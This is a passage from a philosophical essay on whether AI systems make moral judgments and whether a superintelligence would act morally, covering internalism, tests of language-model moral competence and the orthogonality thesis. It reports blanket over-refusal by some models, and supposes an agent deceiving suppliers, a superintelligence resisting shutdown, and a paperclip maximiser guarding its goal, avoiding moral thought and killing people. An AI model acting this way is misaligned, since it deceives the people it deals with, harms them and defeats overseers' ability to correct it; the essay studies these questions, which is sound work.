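If a chatbot only answers questions and has no way to act, we can't learn anything about its motives from its inaction, just as we can't learn anything about a paralysed man's motives from the fact that he stays in bed. The chatbot may resemble Roskies's patients, who do well on moral tests and behave badly outside the laboratory, but they are able to act. To learn about the chatbot's motives, we would have to give it something to do, as the purchasing agent's developer has done.

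A closer counterpart is a system that has relevant information but doesn't use it when choosing. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that in strategic games, models could hold or state accurate beliefs without turning them into the best moves. The researchers could still read the hidden fact from the network layers where the move took shape, so the information was available but unused. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) discusses a similar conflict in an agent that keeps conclusions its self-assessment rejects. It traces this to information that guides which conclusions the agent keeps but is missing from the self-assessment.

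The comparison with the patients is loose, though. The game-playing models failed to use facts about the game. To match what Roskies claims about her patients, a model would have to judge that it ought to do something without that judgment affecting what it does. The adult patients also lost a connection between moral judgment and motivation that they once had, which matters to deferred internalists. A machine may never have had that connection.

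*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) found that models sometimes identified the right cancer treatment in their reasoning but then asked for more information instead of recommending it. This resembles caution more than listlessness, because a listless doctor wouldn't bother to ask. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did this in only 3.1% of cases, apparently because it committed more readily to a treatment, often the wrong one.

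### A machine that has lost its drive

Depression weakens Ruth's pursuit of nearly everything, so its counterpart would be a system whose goals all have less effect on what it does. Building one can take more than scaling down the system's utility scores. If an agent always picks the option with the highest expected utility, dividing every score by 100 leaves the options in the same order, so its choices don't change.

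The change does matter if there is a fixed penalty for acting. Suppose the penalty is 1, and closing an honest deal is worth 3 more to the agent than doing nothing. It closes the deal. If an engineer divides its utility scores by 10, the deal is worth only 0.3 more, and the agent does nothing. But if it has to choose between honest and dishonest deals that carry the same penalty, it still picks the honest one. It is still motivated, as Ruth is if she asks her relative to drive her to the hospital, so the case doesn't refute strong internalism.

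Another way to weaken an agent is to make its choices more random. Suppose it chooses an honest deal over a dishonest one with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−βd))

where d is how much more it values the honest deal and β is how strongly its values control its choices. If d is 1, the agent picks the honest deal 99.3% of the time when β is 5, 73.1% when β is 1, and 52.5% when β is 0.1. Even the last figure satisfies strong internalism. When β is 0 the agent chooses at random, and if it could still judge that it ought to be honest, it would be a counterexample. But its values would then have no effect on anything it did, and it would be doubtful whether it still had them. This agent isn't much like Ruth in any case, since it would keep making deals, only badly.

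Either kind of weakening would also make the agent worse at pursuing low prices, so it would leave good offers unanswered or pay too much for pumps. The purchasing agent does neither. The artificial agents that worry people also pursue their other goals with full vigour, so they are much more like Patrick than like Ruth.

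## When a language model calls an act wrong, is it making a moral judgment?

Suppose the purchasing agent runs on a large language model, a neural network trained first to predict the next word in a vast body of human writing and then to give helpful and acceptable answers. People often condemn deception in writing, so the model would probably produce the sentence "deceiving suppliers is wrong" whether or not it had any view about deception. The manager can therefore learn very little from the sentence alone. The account of moral judgment she accepts determines what else she needs to find out.

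### What each account requires

According to strong internalism, a model that judges it wrong to deceive suppliers must have some motive not to do so. Its choice between equally priced deals can reveal such a motive, but with a language model it is less clear who the agent is. The same network can write as a scrupulous accountant or a crooked salesman, depending on its instructions. If the accountant condemns deception and the salesman deceives, this doesn't count against internalism, because the judgment and the missing motive may belong to different characters. A fair test has to present the moral question and the choice under the same instructions.

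Training could have produced the motive separately from the verdict, so the manager should also check whether the two change together. Suppose an argument persuades the model that a certain bluff is fair because everyone in the trade recognises it as a bluff. If the model then becomes less reluctant to use that bluff, its verdicts and its reluctance probably have a common source.

Expressivists are noncognitivists who say that moral sentences express attitudes, so on their view the model makes a moral judgment only if it has the attitude its sentence expresses. If that attitude is something like a plan to deal honestly, it should affect what the model does before any negotiation starts. For example, the model would leave time to find real rival offers, and it would notice a conflict if the manager told it to promise a payment date that the company can't meet. A model that condemned deception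 but planned as if lying were always an option would be more like an actor reciting a line than a speaker making a moral judgment.

For an externalist cognitivist, a model that calls deceiving suppliers wrong is making a moral judgment if it believes that deceiving them is wrong. A model with this belief should rely on it in other reasoning, for instance by inferring that it is also wrong to get a colleague to deceive them. It should recognise deception in unfamiliar forms and change its verdict when it learns something relevant, such as that the supplier knew the false claim was a joke. Its choices between deals matter only as evidence of what it believes.

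On the inverted-commas reading, the model represents only what people call wrong. It could still draw many of the same inferences as a model that makes moral judgments, because people also call it wrong to deceive someone through a colleague. The difference should appear in cases where the model's answer could differ from public opinion.

### Is the easiest account to build more likely to be true?

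Frank and Klincewicz (2016), in *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems*, work out what an engineer would have to build under these accounts. A moral realist could hope for a "moral microscope", a machine that detects moral facts people miss, although we could check its answers only against our own considered opinions. A more modest project is to copy whatever people do when they make moral judgments. If externalism is true, the copy only has to tell right from wrong. If internalism is true, it also has to be capable of acting on the difference, which Frank and Klincewicz think makes the engineer's task "an order-of-magnitude more difficult".

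They also recommend cognitivism to engineers, because programs already process sentences, whereas it is hard to say what would give a program the felt quality of fear. The least demanding design therefore combines antirealism, cognitivism and externalism, which they say is relatively rare among philosophers.

These are practical grounds for preferring externalism, and Frank and Klincewicz concede that being easy to build will never make up for getting morality wrong. It is hard to see how ease of building could be evidence for externalism. A machine that prints "ouch" when someone hits it is much easier to build than one that suffers, but this doesn't suggest that printing "ouch" is enough for being in pain. If internalism is true, an engineer who follows externalism has built an easier machine that doesn't make moral judgments. If we already knew that her machine made moral judgments, we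 could test internalism by checking whether the machine had any motive to act on them. But the two sides disagree about whether it makes them.

The estimate of difficulty is also out of date. Frank and Klincewicz had in mind symbolic programming languages such as PROLOG and LISP, and they found it hard to see what motivation could be for a machine. If motivation is just a tendency to act, a developer can now produce it by rewarding a model for honest deals. It is harder to connect that tendency to the model's judgment so that one changes with the other.

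Cognitivism requires more for a moral judgment than they suggest. A PROLOG program can store "wrong(deceiving)" and derive further lines from it, but it would do the same with "wrong(x17)", and it is doubtful that it believes anything about deceiving. A cognitivist externalist still has to distinguish a belief from a stored sentence.

### Does the model respond to moral reasons?

A model that believes deception is wrong should be sensitive to what makes it wrong. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues draw a related distinction between moral performance, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence, the ability to produce them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. As *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) explains, Haas and colleagues think tests of performance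 face a "facsimile problem", because a model may imitate the form of moral reasoning without stable commitments. They recommend tests that try to expose imitation as well as tests that try to confirm competence.

This definition of competence doesn't require motivation, so a model could be fully competent and not care. But according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), current models lack moral competence if we reserve the term for agents capable of motivation, responsibility and concern for others. Evidence about competence in Haas and colleagues' sense bears mainly on whether a model has moral beliefs, and leaves the internalist's question open.

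Much of that evidence is weaker than it looks. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested the moral competence of language models. All but one asked for verdicts, and 52 compared the verdicts with a reference answer, often the opinions of people recruited online. A model that only reports convention should do well on that comparison. Only 33 papers asked models to justify their verdicts, and 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning. None tested whether the justification was the actual basis for the verdict. The purchasing agent might call deception wrong because "wrong" often follows "deceiving" in its training text, and then write a good explanation about trust.

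Almost all of these papers also gave models cases already reduced to the morally important facts. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this helped. In the first experiment, six models and members of the public analysed 12 scenarios from earlier research, and 590 judges compared the answers in pairs. The judges rated four of the models above the public at identifying what mattered morally, and no model did significantly worse than the public on any of five questions. The second experiment used 12 unpublished scenarios that mixed the important facts with irrelevant ones and avoided morally loaded words. In this experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did worse than the public at identifying what mattered. The paper's estimates imply that a judge would prefer Claude's answer to the human one about 53% of the time in the first experiment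 and 41% in the second.

This suggests that some models had relied on the scenario writers to point out what was important. But the researchers had chosen the best human answer to each scenario, so the models were compared with selected members of the public. Professional philosophers also did no better than the public on any question. Either their training doesn't help with such cases or the judges were responding to something other than the quality of the reasoning.

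However, Lazar's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* describes a later, larger test by his research group, in which models listed the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases. The models' lists stayed much the same when the group added irrelevant details, a surrounding chat or other distractions. Lazar admits that the test may be too easy, although a very small model failed it.

Lazar reports a similar revision of MoReBench, a set of 1,000 cases for which philosophers wrote detailed marking criteria. The best models' analyses scored only about 60% to 70%. When Lazar and Menghang Zhu had models write the criteria themselves, the scores rose as high as 89%. He concludes that reasoning well about a single written case is "either solved or solvable". Lazar took part in most of this research, including the study with the less favorable result, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

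### Does the verdict survive rewording?

Even if Lazar is right, the purchasing agent might analyse each deal well without a stable belief about deception. If it condemns "lying about a rival bid" but accepts "citing a competing quote that doesn't exist", it is responding to the wording rather than the act.

Early models' moral verdicts often depended on how a case was worded. Kilov and colleagues describe research from 2022 in which rewording a case without changing its moral content reversed models' verdicts. In 2023 Scherrer and colleagues gave models 1,367 moral scenarios. MINT Research's *Language Model Moral Competence* reports that most models chose the common-sense action in clear cases and expressed uncertainty in ambiguous ones. But it also reports that when Yuan and colleagues tested 20 models in 2024, even the leading ones gave the same answer to different wordings of a dilemma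 only 60% to 80% of the time. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the figures are mostly of historical interest.

A more demanding test is whether a model's judgments are consistent with each other. Lazar, Elena Ajayi and Angelica Chowdhury took 100 statements and wrote seven versions of each, each clearly better than the one before. The models' answers matched the intended order about 97% of the time. The researchers then had the models choose between each version and 30 other statements, repeating every choice 20 times. A model that ranks saving ten people above saving five should choose saving ten over a third option at least as often as it chooses saving five over that option. The best models scored between 70% and 80% for coherence, compared with 10% for a model trained only to predict text.

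People's moral judgments are often incoherent too, and we still credit them with moral beliefs, so a score of 75% doesn't show that a model has none. It is more informative that models were more coherent about the kinds of statement that their developers' safety training covers than about others. That training probably covers deception in business, so an externalist could reasonably credit a good current model with something that functions as a belief that deceiving suppliers is wrong. She should be less confident about its verdict on a moral question that nobody trained it to answer.

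### Does the model only report what people call wrong?

A model that only reports convention could pass all these tests. From training on what people write about deception, it could identify the features they object to, however the case is worded, without objecting to anything itself. But we should expect such a model to change its verdict when given evidence that most people disagree.

The evidence on whether models follow the majority is mixed. In 2025 Sachdeva and van Nuenen gave seven models more than 10,000 personal conflicts from an online forum where users vote on who was in the wrong. MINT Research reports that Llama 2 blamed the person telling the story in 79.2% of cases, while Claude Haiku cleared them in 86.9%. The two could not have differed so much if both were accurately reporting the same public opinion. But a habit of blaming or reassuring people isn't a moral standard either.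 The models' pooled verdicts were close to the human consensus, which one would also expect if each model were reporting that consensus inaccurately.

Some other departures from human opinion don't show that a model judges independently. Ahmad and Takemoto tested 52 models in 2025 on whom a driverless car should spare in an accident. On a scale where 1 means that a feature always decides the outcome, GPT-4 had preferences above 0.9 where people's were about 0.6. A model that only reports the majority view could produce this gap, because if most people would spare the larger group, it will give that answer every time.

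MINT Research also describes a 2024 study in which English-trained models expressed individualistic moral beliefs, while Chinese-trained ones gave priority to family and social cohesion. People, too, absorb moral opinions from the society they grow up in, and we don't usually say that they are only reporting its conventions. So the difference between the models doesn't by itself show that they are only reporting the conventions in their training text.

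A model told that opinion differs may change its verdict only because it has learned to agree with its users, which researchers call sycophancy, or keep it because it doesn't believe what the user says about public opinion. To separate these possibilities, the manager could show the purchasing agent a credible survey in which 80% of buyers see nothing wrong with inventing rival offers. She would then ask what most buyers think and, separately, whether the practice is wrong. If the agent only reports buyers' opinions, both answers should change. If it has a standard of its own, it can change its answer about buyers and still condemn the practice. An agent that still condemns it might instead be reporting the opinion of the wider public, so she should repeat the test with surveys of other groups.

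She could also use the distinction between moral wrongs and breaches of convention, which James Blair tested psychopaths on. If the company changes its rules, wearing jeans to meetings may become acceptable, but deceiving suppliers should still be wrong. In 2024, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* noted that it was not obvious that a language model could make such fine distinctions. In that study, the model's advantage over people in answer quality was larger for moral wrongs than for breaches of convention, but this doesn't show that the model could tell the two apart.

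In 2026 Cameron Pattison, Lorenzo Manuali and Lazar asked models to help users get around rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, in cases where helping would harm nobody. For comparison, they included requests that a model should refuse. Lazar reports that OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in every condition. Grok, xAI's model, helped with the harmless requests but also with many harmful ones, while Claude and Gemini were better at telling the two apart.

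A model that refuses to help no matter what the rule is like seems to treat the rule's existence as decisive, which fits the inverted-commas reading. But a model could judge a rule unjust and still refuse because its training rewarded caution. Lazar attributes such blanket refusals to training rather than to a limit on what the models can do.

Suppose a model passed all these tests and also condemned a practice that nobody had criticised before. A defender of the inverted-commas reading could say that the model was reporting what people would call wrong if they thought harder. This reply keeps the reading only by replacing actual convention with an idealised one. A belief about what people would condemn on full reflection is similar to the belief about one's fully rational self that Michael Smith takes a moral judgment to be. The more we idealise the convention, the harder it is for a cognitivist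 to say why reporting it falls short of moral belief. An internalist can still object that a model could accurately report what ideal people would condemn without being motivated by it.

### Ethics of its own

Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, asks what it would take for an AI to have ethics of its own, and not just principles that engineers gave it. Lu's three conditions are that the AI can work out which moral principles it should follow, intends to do what is right by those principles, and revises them when it finds inconsistencies. Lu defines all three by what they do in the system and leaves open whether they involve consciousness. An intention is a state that organises action and guides deliberation, so an AI could have moral intentions without humanlike desires or feelings. Such intentions would probably still provide the motivation that internalists require, since a state that guides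 action is a motive in their sense.

Lu holds that current language models don't have ethics of their own. They produce moral sentences by predicting the next token and can't derive the principles they should follow. Refusing harmful requests because of constraints that developers imposed doesn't show that they have moral intentions. Lu likens these models to Deep Blue rather than AlphaGo. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 by searching through huge numbers of moves with evaluation rules that people had designed, and few observers thought that it understood chess. It is harder to deny that AlphaGo and its successors had some insight into Go, because they found new strategies that professionals then studied and adopted.

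The point about predicting tokens doesn't establish this. Lu grants that AlphaGo makes a move because it calculates that the move is most likely to win, and still credits it with insight. Similarly, a model could predict the next token partly by reasoning about what is wrong. Whether any model has arrived at a moral principle that its training didn't supply is an empirical question. Lu's conditions are also stricter than moral judgment requires. A boy who learned all his principles from his parents and has never questioned them may not have ethics of his own in Lu's sense, but he can judge that lying is wrong.

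### Remorse and moral zombies

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, thinks the problem is not just a result of how current systems work. He imagines Adam, whose father is in a coma. If Adam lets his father die, the father's organs could save three people. Adam asks an app that reproduces the advice of a panel of ethicists, does what it suggests and sleeps well. Relying on an app to calculate a mortgage would be sensible, but Adam seems shallow for relying on one here. Sparrow, drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, thinks this is because a moral decision belongs to a particular person in a way that a calculation does not. If Adam comes to think he chose wrongly, he will feel remorse for his own decision, whatever the app advised.

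Moral advice also depends on who gives it. We listen to people whose lives and manner show that they understand what is at stake, and Sparrow says such people stand behind their words. He argues that a machine can't, because it has no life of the right kind and no face or body expressive enough for us to tell a wise machine from a foolish one. He also finds it hard to imagine a machine feeling remorse. He concludes that machines can't be ethical, and that designers and users are responsible for whatever their machines do.

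Carissa Véliz reached a related conclusion with a different argument. In 2021 she compared algorithms to "moral zombies", imaginary beings that behave like moral agents but feel nothing. She argued that a being without feelings can't value anything, and so can't act for moral reasons or be responsible for what it does.

Lu replies to such worries that we don't have direct access to other people's experience. We credit them with morality because of how they behave, respond to reasons, and justify and revise their views. This only partly answers Sparrow, who thinks we see other people's feelings in their faces and bodies rather than infer them from evidence, and that no amount of a machine's output could remove our doubt about what is going on inside it. But researchers can also examine and alter a network's internal states, which could reduce the doubt even if it did not remove it.

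A better reply is that authority, responsibility and remorse are different from judgment. A glib teenager who tells Adam that it would be wrong to let his father die has no moral authority and may never be troubled by what he said, but he can still judge that it would be wrong. Sparrow and Véliz may be right that nobody should defer to the purchasing agent on moral questions or blame it for its lies, but it doesn't follow that the agent has no moral beliefs. They would also need to show that a being incapable of remorse or feeling can't judge an act wrong, which externalists who think amoralists are possible would deny.

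Another of Véliz's arguments applies more directly to judgment. She thinks one must have felt pain to understand what it is to inflict it. If so, a model that feels nothing might not fully understand why cruelty is wrong. The argument is weaker for deceiving suppliers. A supplier who never discovers the lie may suffer no pain, and one can explain why lying to him is wrong by saying that he agreed to a price because of an offer that did not exist.

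## If internalism is true, must a superintelligence act morally?

If the purchasing agent lies to suppliers, its owner can switch it off. A superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds humans in nearly every cognitive domain, might prevent that, so it would be very reassuring if it were bound to act morally. Internalism seems to offer an argument that it would be. A superintelligence would presumably know right from wrong better than we do, and internalists say that anyone who judges an act wrong has some motive to avoid it.

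### The orthogonality thesis

Anyone who accepts this argument has to reject the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) states this thesis as the claim that an agent at almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, have almost any final goal, meaning a goal that it pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means roughly instrumental rationality, or skill at prediction, planning and choosing means. His best-known example is a superintelligence that wants only to maximise the number of paperclips and turns all available matter, including people, into them.

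Bostrom allows some exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple system cannot hold complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), Armstrong says that the thesis is false if taken literally. He defends a narrower version, on which highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal that is not unmanageably complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence.

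The thesis is about what is possible, and it leaves open whether the intelligent machines that companies build will tend to be good. Anyone who denies it must say that some goals are impossible for a highly intelligent agent, and Armstrong tries to show how strong that claim is. He imagines a powerful and truthful being that orders a society to design an efficient algorithm for maximising paperclips. The being promises that nobody will ever run the algorithm, and threatens to destroy everyone if the society fails. The society has vast resources and a million years. Someone who thinks that a superintelligence must be moral has to say that the society would fail.

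That is hard to believe, but its implausibility isn't quite a refutation. We accept that no society could build a perpetual motion machine, however badly it wanted one, because we have an argument that such machines are impossible. We need to know whether there is a comparable argument here.

### From moral truth to moral action

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, point out that a superintelligence would by definition be better than us at ethical reasoning. If a machine that plays the board game Go can work out that a bribe would help it win, they ask, why wouldn't it also ask whether its goals are worth having? Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers that it might. The machine could easily work out that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments, but if all it wants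 is to win at Go, knowing this won't change what it does.

So the argument also needs a premise about motivation. Häggström (2019), in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, had already considered moral realism as a challenge to the orthogonality thesis. In outline, the objection is:

1. There are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks of them.
2. A superintelligence would know them.
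3. Whoever judges an act right is motivated to do it.
4. So a superintelligence would act morally.

Häggström calls the combination that would make this work the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it but thinks it could be true. (His name for the second premise is "moral cognitivism", which in this debate usually means only that moral judgments are beliefs.)

Two of the premises, realism and internalism, are fairly popular among metaethicists. If the two views were unrelated, the PhilPapers figures would imply that about 27% of metaethicists hold both. But Dung thinks realists are more likely than other philosophers to be externalists, which would make the true figure lower.

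The conclusion is also less reassuring than it sounds, because a superintelligence that acts morally might still kill us. Häggström recalls a passage in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) about hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that we ought to maximise pleasure. If that view is true, a moral superintelligence would have strong reasons to turn all the matter it could reach into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are very inefficient by that standard, so it would kill us. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which it would leave us the Milky Way and take almost all the rest of the accessible universe, but a machine that strictly followed hedonistic utilitarianism would not agree to this.

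### Right answers without moral judgments

Dung grants, for the sake of argument, strong internalism, the version that allows no exceptions. He imagines a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and then, without hesitation, turns everyone into paperclips. Strong internalism does not rule this out; it implies only that the machine never sincerely judged killing wrong.

This reply also undermines the second premise. We expect a superintelligence to know the moral truths because it would be better than us at predicting what thoughtful people will say about a new case, finding inconsistencies in moral theories and writing papers on ethics. But if strong internalism is true, a machine with all these abilities still makes no moral judgments without the relevant motivation. A machine that doesn't judge that killing is wrong doesn't know that it is wrong. We would therefore have to find out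 what motivates the machine before we could credit it with moral knowledge, so we couldn't use that knowledge to infer its motivation.

The argument works only if "know" means the same thing throughout. If knowing means being able to give the right answers, the second premise is plausible, but internalism doesn't imply that such knowledge motivates. If it means making true moral judgments in the internalist's sense, the third premise applies, but a machine's intelligence isn't enough to show that it has such knowledge.

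A defender could reply that the machine would then be ignorant of something ordinary people know, which is odd for a superintelligence. How odd this is depends on why the machine fails to make the judgment. On Tresan's view, it may share our belief about killing and so lack no information; we just don't call its belief a moral judgment. On McDowell's view, it really does fail to see something. We could refuse to call a machine with such a gap superintelligent, and then every superintelligence would see what is wrong with killing, but a machine with only that gap could still plan better than any government on Earth.

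*Against Coercion* (2026) has a similar problem. It argues that if moral realism is true, an AI that is a genuine moral agent will adopt the objective values whatever its designers want. Perhaps it will, but that would mean an AI that ignores those values isn't a genuine moral agent, and we would still need a way to tell in advance which kind we were building.

### A motive of 1 against a motive of 1,000

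Suppose the superintelligence does judge killing wrong and has a motive not to kill. Internalists say only that moral judgment brings some motivation, but the conclusion requires this motivation to outweigh any competing ones.

An agent might score plans by giving 1 point for every human life spared and 1,000 points for every paperclip produced. If two plans produce equally many paperclips, the agent always picks the one that spares more people, so it has the motivation that strong internalism requires. But that motivation can be outweighed. The agent would destroy a town of 50,000 people to make 51 more paperclips, because the paperclips are worth 51,000 points and the people 50,000. It would kill all eight billion of us to make slightly more than eight million paperclips.

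Häggström avoids this problem by requiring a kind of internalism under which an agent who knows the moral truth must act on it. That would make the argument valid, but this kind of internalism is close to the view that Mackie found in Plato, which contemporary philosophers reject. The popularity of ordinary internalism therefore does not support the premise the argument requires.

A weak moral motive could still make a large difference to an agent with limited ambitions. An agent that wanted only a million paperclips could make them from a tonne of wire, and then no other goal would compete with its concern for human life. A paperclip maximiser can never make enough paperclips, so that goal would always compete with its moral concern.

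### Three ways to do without Hume

Bostrom says the Humean theory of motivation, if true, would support the orthogonality thesis by removing the worry that intelligence leads to certain beliefs, which in turn produce certain motives. But he gives three ways the orthogonality thesis could be true even if some beliefs motivate by themselves.

The first is that the agent may have standing desires strong enough to override whatever its beliefs motivate it to do. The agent that cares 1,000 times as much about a paperclip as about a life is an example. To exclude such agents, an anti-Humean would have to say that moral beliefs can also weaken opposing desires. This sometimes seems to happen to people, as when a man who comes to think that eating meat is wrong loses his taste for it. But others who come to think so go on craving meat for years, so moral belief doesn't necessarily have this effect.

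The second is that even great intelligence may not bring the motivating beliefs with it. An agent might be superb at planning and still lack some faculty it needs to understand moral facts fully. In *Superintelligence 9*, an online discussion of Bostrom's argument, one reader has some sympathy for the idea that moral beliefs motivate but finds this second claim hard to refute.

To predict and outwit people, a machine may need to understand their morality, but only in the sense of knowing what they believe is wrong. A historian can predict how an inquisitor will treat a heretic without thinking that heresy is wrong. Even if all our moral beliefs were true, the machine could predict us from the fact that we hold them. Inverted-commas judgments express this knowledge of what people believe.

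The third possibility is that a superintelligence is so alien that nothing in it functions as a belief or a desire. It would then have no moral beliefs to motivate it. The same reader finds such a machine hard to imagine, partly because it is unclear what would count as functioning like a belief. Anything that plans well presumably has some states that track the world and others that determine what it pursues, and on Smith's undemanding account these may already be beliefs and desires. This is the least convincing of the three possibilities, but Bostrom needs only one of them to work.

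### Protecting a goal from moral thought

A machine able to reflect on its goals might still decide to keep them. Häggström imagines a paperclip maximiser wondering whether it would be better to preserve ecosystems instead. Its only standard for what counts as better is the number of paperclips. It will normally make more of them if it keeps its present goal, so it does not change. Dung compares this to wanting your football team to win. If you started supporting another team, you might join it, making your present team less likely to win, so you have a reason not to change sides.

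However, an agent can sometimes serve its current final goals by changing them. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximiser and orders it to care about ecosystems instead. The captor promises to build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if the maximiser obeys, and threatens to smash it and destroy every paperclip it can find if it refuses. The maximiser rewrites its goal because doing so will lead to more paperclips. Bostrom mentions a less exotic case, in which an agent makes keeping its commitments a final goal and lets others verify this so that they will trust it enough to make deals. A superintelligence could therefore acquire a final goal that we would call moral without ever having made a moral judgment.

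This shows that a paperclip maximiser would not usually choose to become moral, but an anti-Humean internalist doesn't have to say that it would. On her view, the machine would acquire the new motive in making the moral judgment, whether or not its existing goals favoured the change. Häggström concedes that his reasoning here is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable goal of this kind, which is part of what the objection denies.

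The machine might foresee, however, that judging killing to be wrong would make it produce fewer paperclips. It would then have an instrumental reason not to make the judgment. A man who suspects that a film about slaughterhouses would put him off meat may decide not to watch it. The machine could likewise avoid asking whether killing is wrong, and ask only what people would say about it. It has this reason to avoid moral thought only if moral judgments motivate by themselves, because otherwise it could study ethics without becoming less motivated to make paperclips.

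This strategy might come too late. A system that learns from human writing will encounter the arguments against killing long before it can plan to avoid them. To want to avoid them, it would also have to suspect that killing is wrong, and that suspicion may already be a tentative moral judgment that motivates it a little.

### If moral understanding caused good motives

The view that a superintelligence would act morally is easier to defend with a causal claim than with a claim about what moral judgment necessarily involves. The forum post *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* argues that intelligence tends to cause true beliefs, including true moral beliefs, and that believing an act is wrong strongly motivates an agent not to do it. It concludes that superintelligent agents would probably be moral, but concedes in a footnote that other motives could in principle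 outweigh the moral one.

This conclusion is weaker, with "probably" in place of "must", but it would still matter a great deal. It is about what moral understanding causes, not what counts as a moral judgment, so Dung's point about the meaning of internalism doesn't affect it, and internalism doesn't support it. An externalist can accept that moral beliefs usually lead to good motives. Lu makes a similar point about intentions: an externalist can think an AI will commit itself to acting on its moral judgments even though the judgments themselves don't motivate it.

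The evidence on whether more intelligent people behave more morally is anecdotal. Dung cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis. Armstrong lists some who behaved appallingly, including the Nazi physicist Philipp Lenard and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's wartime biological weapons programme. Even if intelligence and goodness were strongly correlated in people, we could infer little about machines. Nearly everyone has some sympathy for others and wants their approval, so cleverer people might behave better only because they are better at seeing how to satisfy those desires.

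The causal claim needs evidence from agents that don't start with such desires. Researchers could train many systems to pursue different goals, without rewarding any of them for moral behaviour. They could then teach half of them ethics and the other half an equally difficult subject, such as tax law, and measure how much of its own goal each system would give up to avoid harming someone. If the systems that had learned ethics gave up more, whatever their goals, that would support the claim. A third group could learn a coherent but false morality. If these systems became just as willing to make sacrifices for what they had learned, moral teaching would motivate machines whether or not it was true, and a superintelligence would be good only if it had also found the right morality.

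Another possibility is that a machine can't be generally competent without real moral understanding, including concern for others. Peter Railton has suggested a cautious version of this idea. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) also rejects the separation of intelligence from values, which it says classical decision theory assumes without argument. To support the idea, researchers would have to show that removing a system's concern for others also makes it worse at unrelated tasks, such as physics or logistics, and that attempts to build highly capable systems without such concern keep failing. A single highly capable system that cared about nobody would show that competence doesn't require concern for others, though the two might still usually occur together.

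The truth could also lie somewhere between the orthogonality thesis and the Tall Order. Häggström, developing a suggestion of Armstrong's, describes an AI's changing goals as a path through the space of possible goals. The orthogonality thesis implies that the path could end almost anywhere, while the Tall Order implies that it always ends at the true morality. There might instead be a modest number of possible end points, some much better for us than others, in which case designers would have to start the AI close to a good one.

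### Do people expect smarter machines to be more moral?

Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, report nine preregistered studies of about 3,900 people, whom they describe as British. In one study, 695 people read about either a man called Tom or a machine called OmegaAI. Some read that experts had rated Tom or OmegaAI extremely high in intelligence, and others read that the rating was very low. Participants thought the highly intelligent agents were more moral, whether human or machine.

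This could mean only that participants expected intelligent agents to understand morality better. So in later studies, Myers and Everett asked separately about moral competence (knowing moral norms, predicting good and bad outcomes and justifying actions) and moral motivation (wanting to help, avoid harm and be fair). They also told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve whatever goals one has, which is close to Bostrom's definition.

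In one of these studies, 362 people rated Tom or OmegaAI twice, first when the agent had very low intelligence and again after a breakthrough had made it vastly more intelligent. The table shows how their ratings changed, on a scale from 1 to 7, as calculated from the paper's statistical estimates.

| Rating | Tom | OmegaAI |
|---|---|---|
| Moral competence | +2.41 | +2.51 |
| Moral motivation | +0.84 | +1.75 |
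| Trustworthiness | +0.19 (not significant) | +2.04 |
| Danger | +0.54 | −0.38 |

Participants expected greater intelligence to improve the machine's motives about twice as much as the man's. Myers and Everett find this remarkable, because we have more reason to link intelligence with morality in people, who depend on cooperation. The fall in expected danger is weak evidence, and it did not appear in another study, in which 365 people judged directly how much the breakthrough would change each trait. They expected the machine to become both more trustworthy and more dangerous, and its moral motivation to increase about as much as the man's.

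These expectations are not evidence that intelligence makes machines moral. Myers and Everett note that more capable AI systems currently tend to match human moral opinions better, but attribute this largely to developers' safety training. A participant who knew this might reasonably expect a more intelligent machine to behave better, although the breakthrough in the story increased only the machine's intelligence. Some of the questions about motivation also partly concern ability. For example, being fair includes being unbiased, and a very unintelligent machine may be unable to do that even if it wants to.

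The studies don't show that people are internalists either, since participants consistently expected competence to improve more than motivation. Participants also seem to have recognized that competence can't be relied on without good motives. In the study with 365 people, those who expected a larger improvement in motivation also expected a larger gain in trustworthiness. When Myers and Everett held expected motivation constant, those who expected a larger improvement in moral competence expected a slightly smaller gain in trustworthiness.

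## Would a fully rational AI have to be moved by moral reasons?

Moral rationalists think that moral requirements are requirements of reason. If they are right, one might hope that machines will become moral by becoming better at reasoning, whatever they wanted at first.

The purchasing agent already plans well, so rationalists have to show what else reason requires. Anyone who relies on rationalism to predict what AI will do also has to show that powerful machines would meet that requirement.

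### Smith: would all rational agents agree?

In *The Moral Problem*, Michael Smith takes a judgment that an act is right to concern what every fully rational agent would want, not just what you would want if you were fully rational. In outline:

1. An act is right in certain circumstances only if all fully rational agents would want people in those circumstances to do it.
2. A fully rational agent has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and has made its desires as coherent and unified as possible.
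3. Whatever desires such agents began with, they would end up agreeing about what to do in each set of circumstances.

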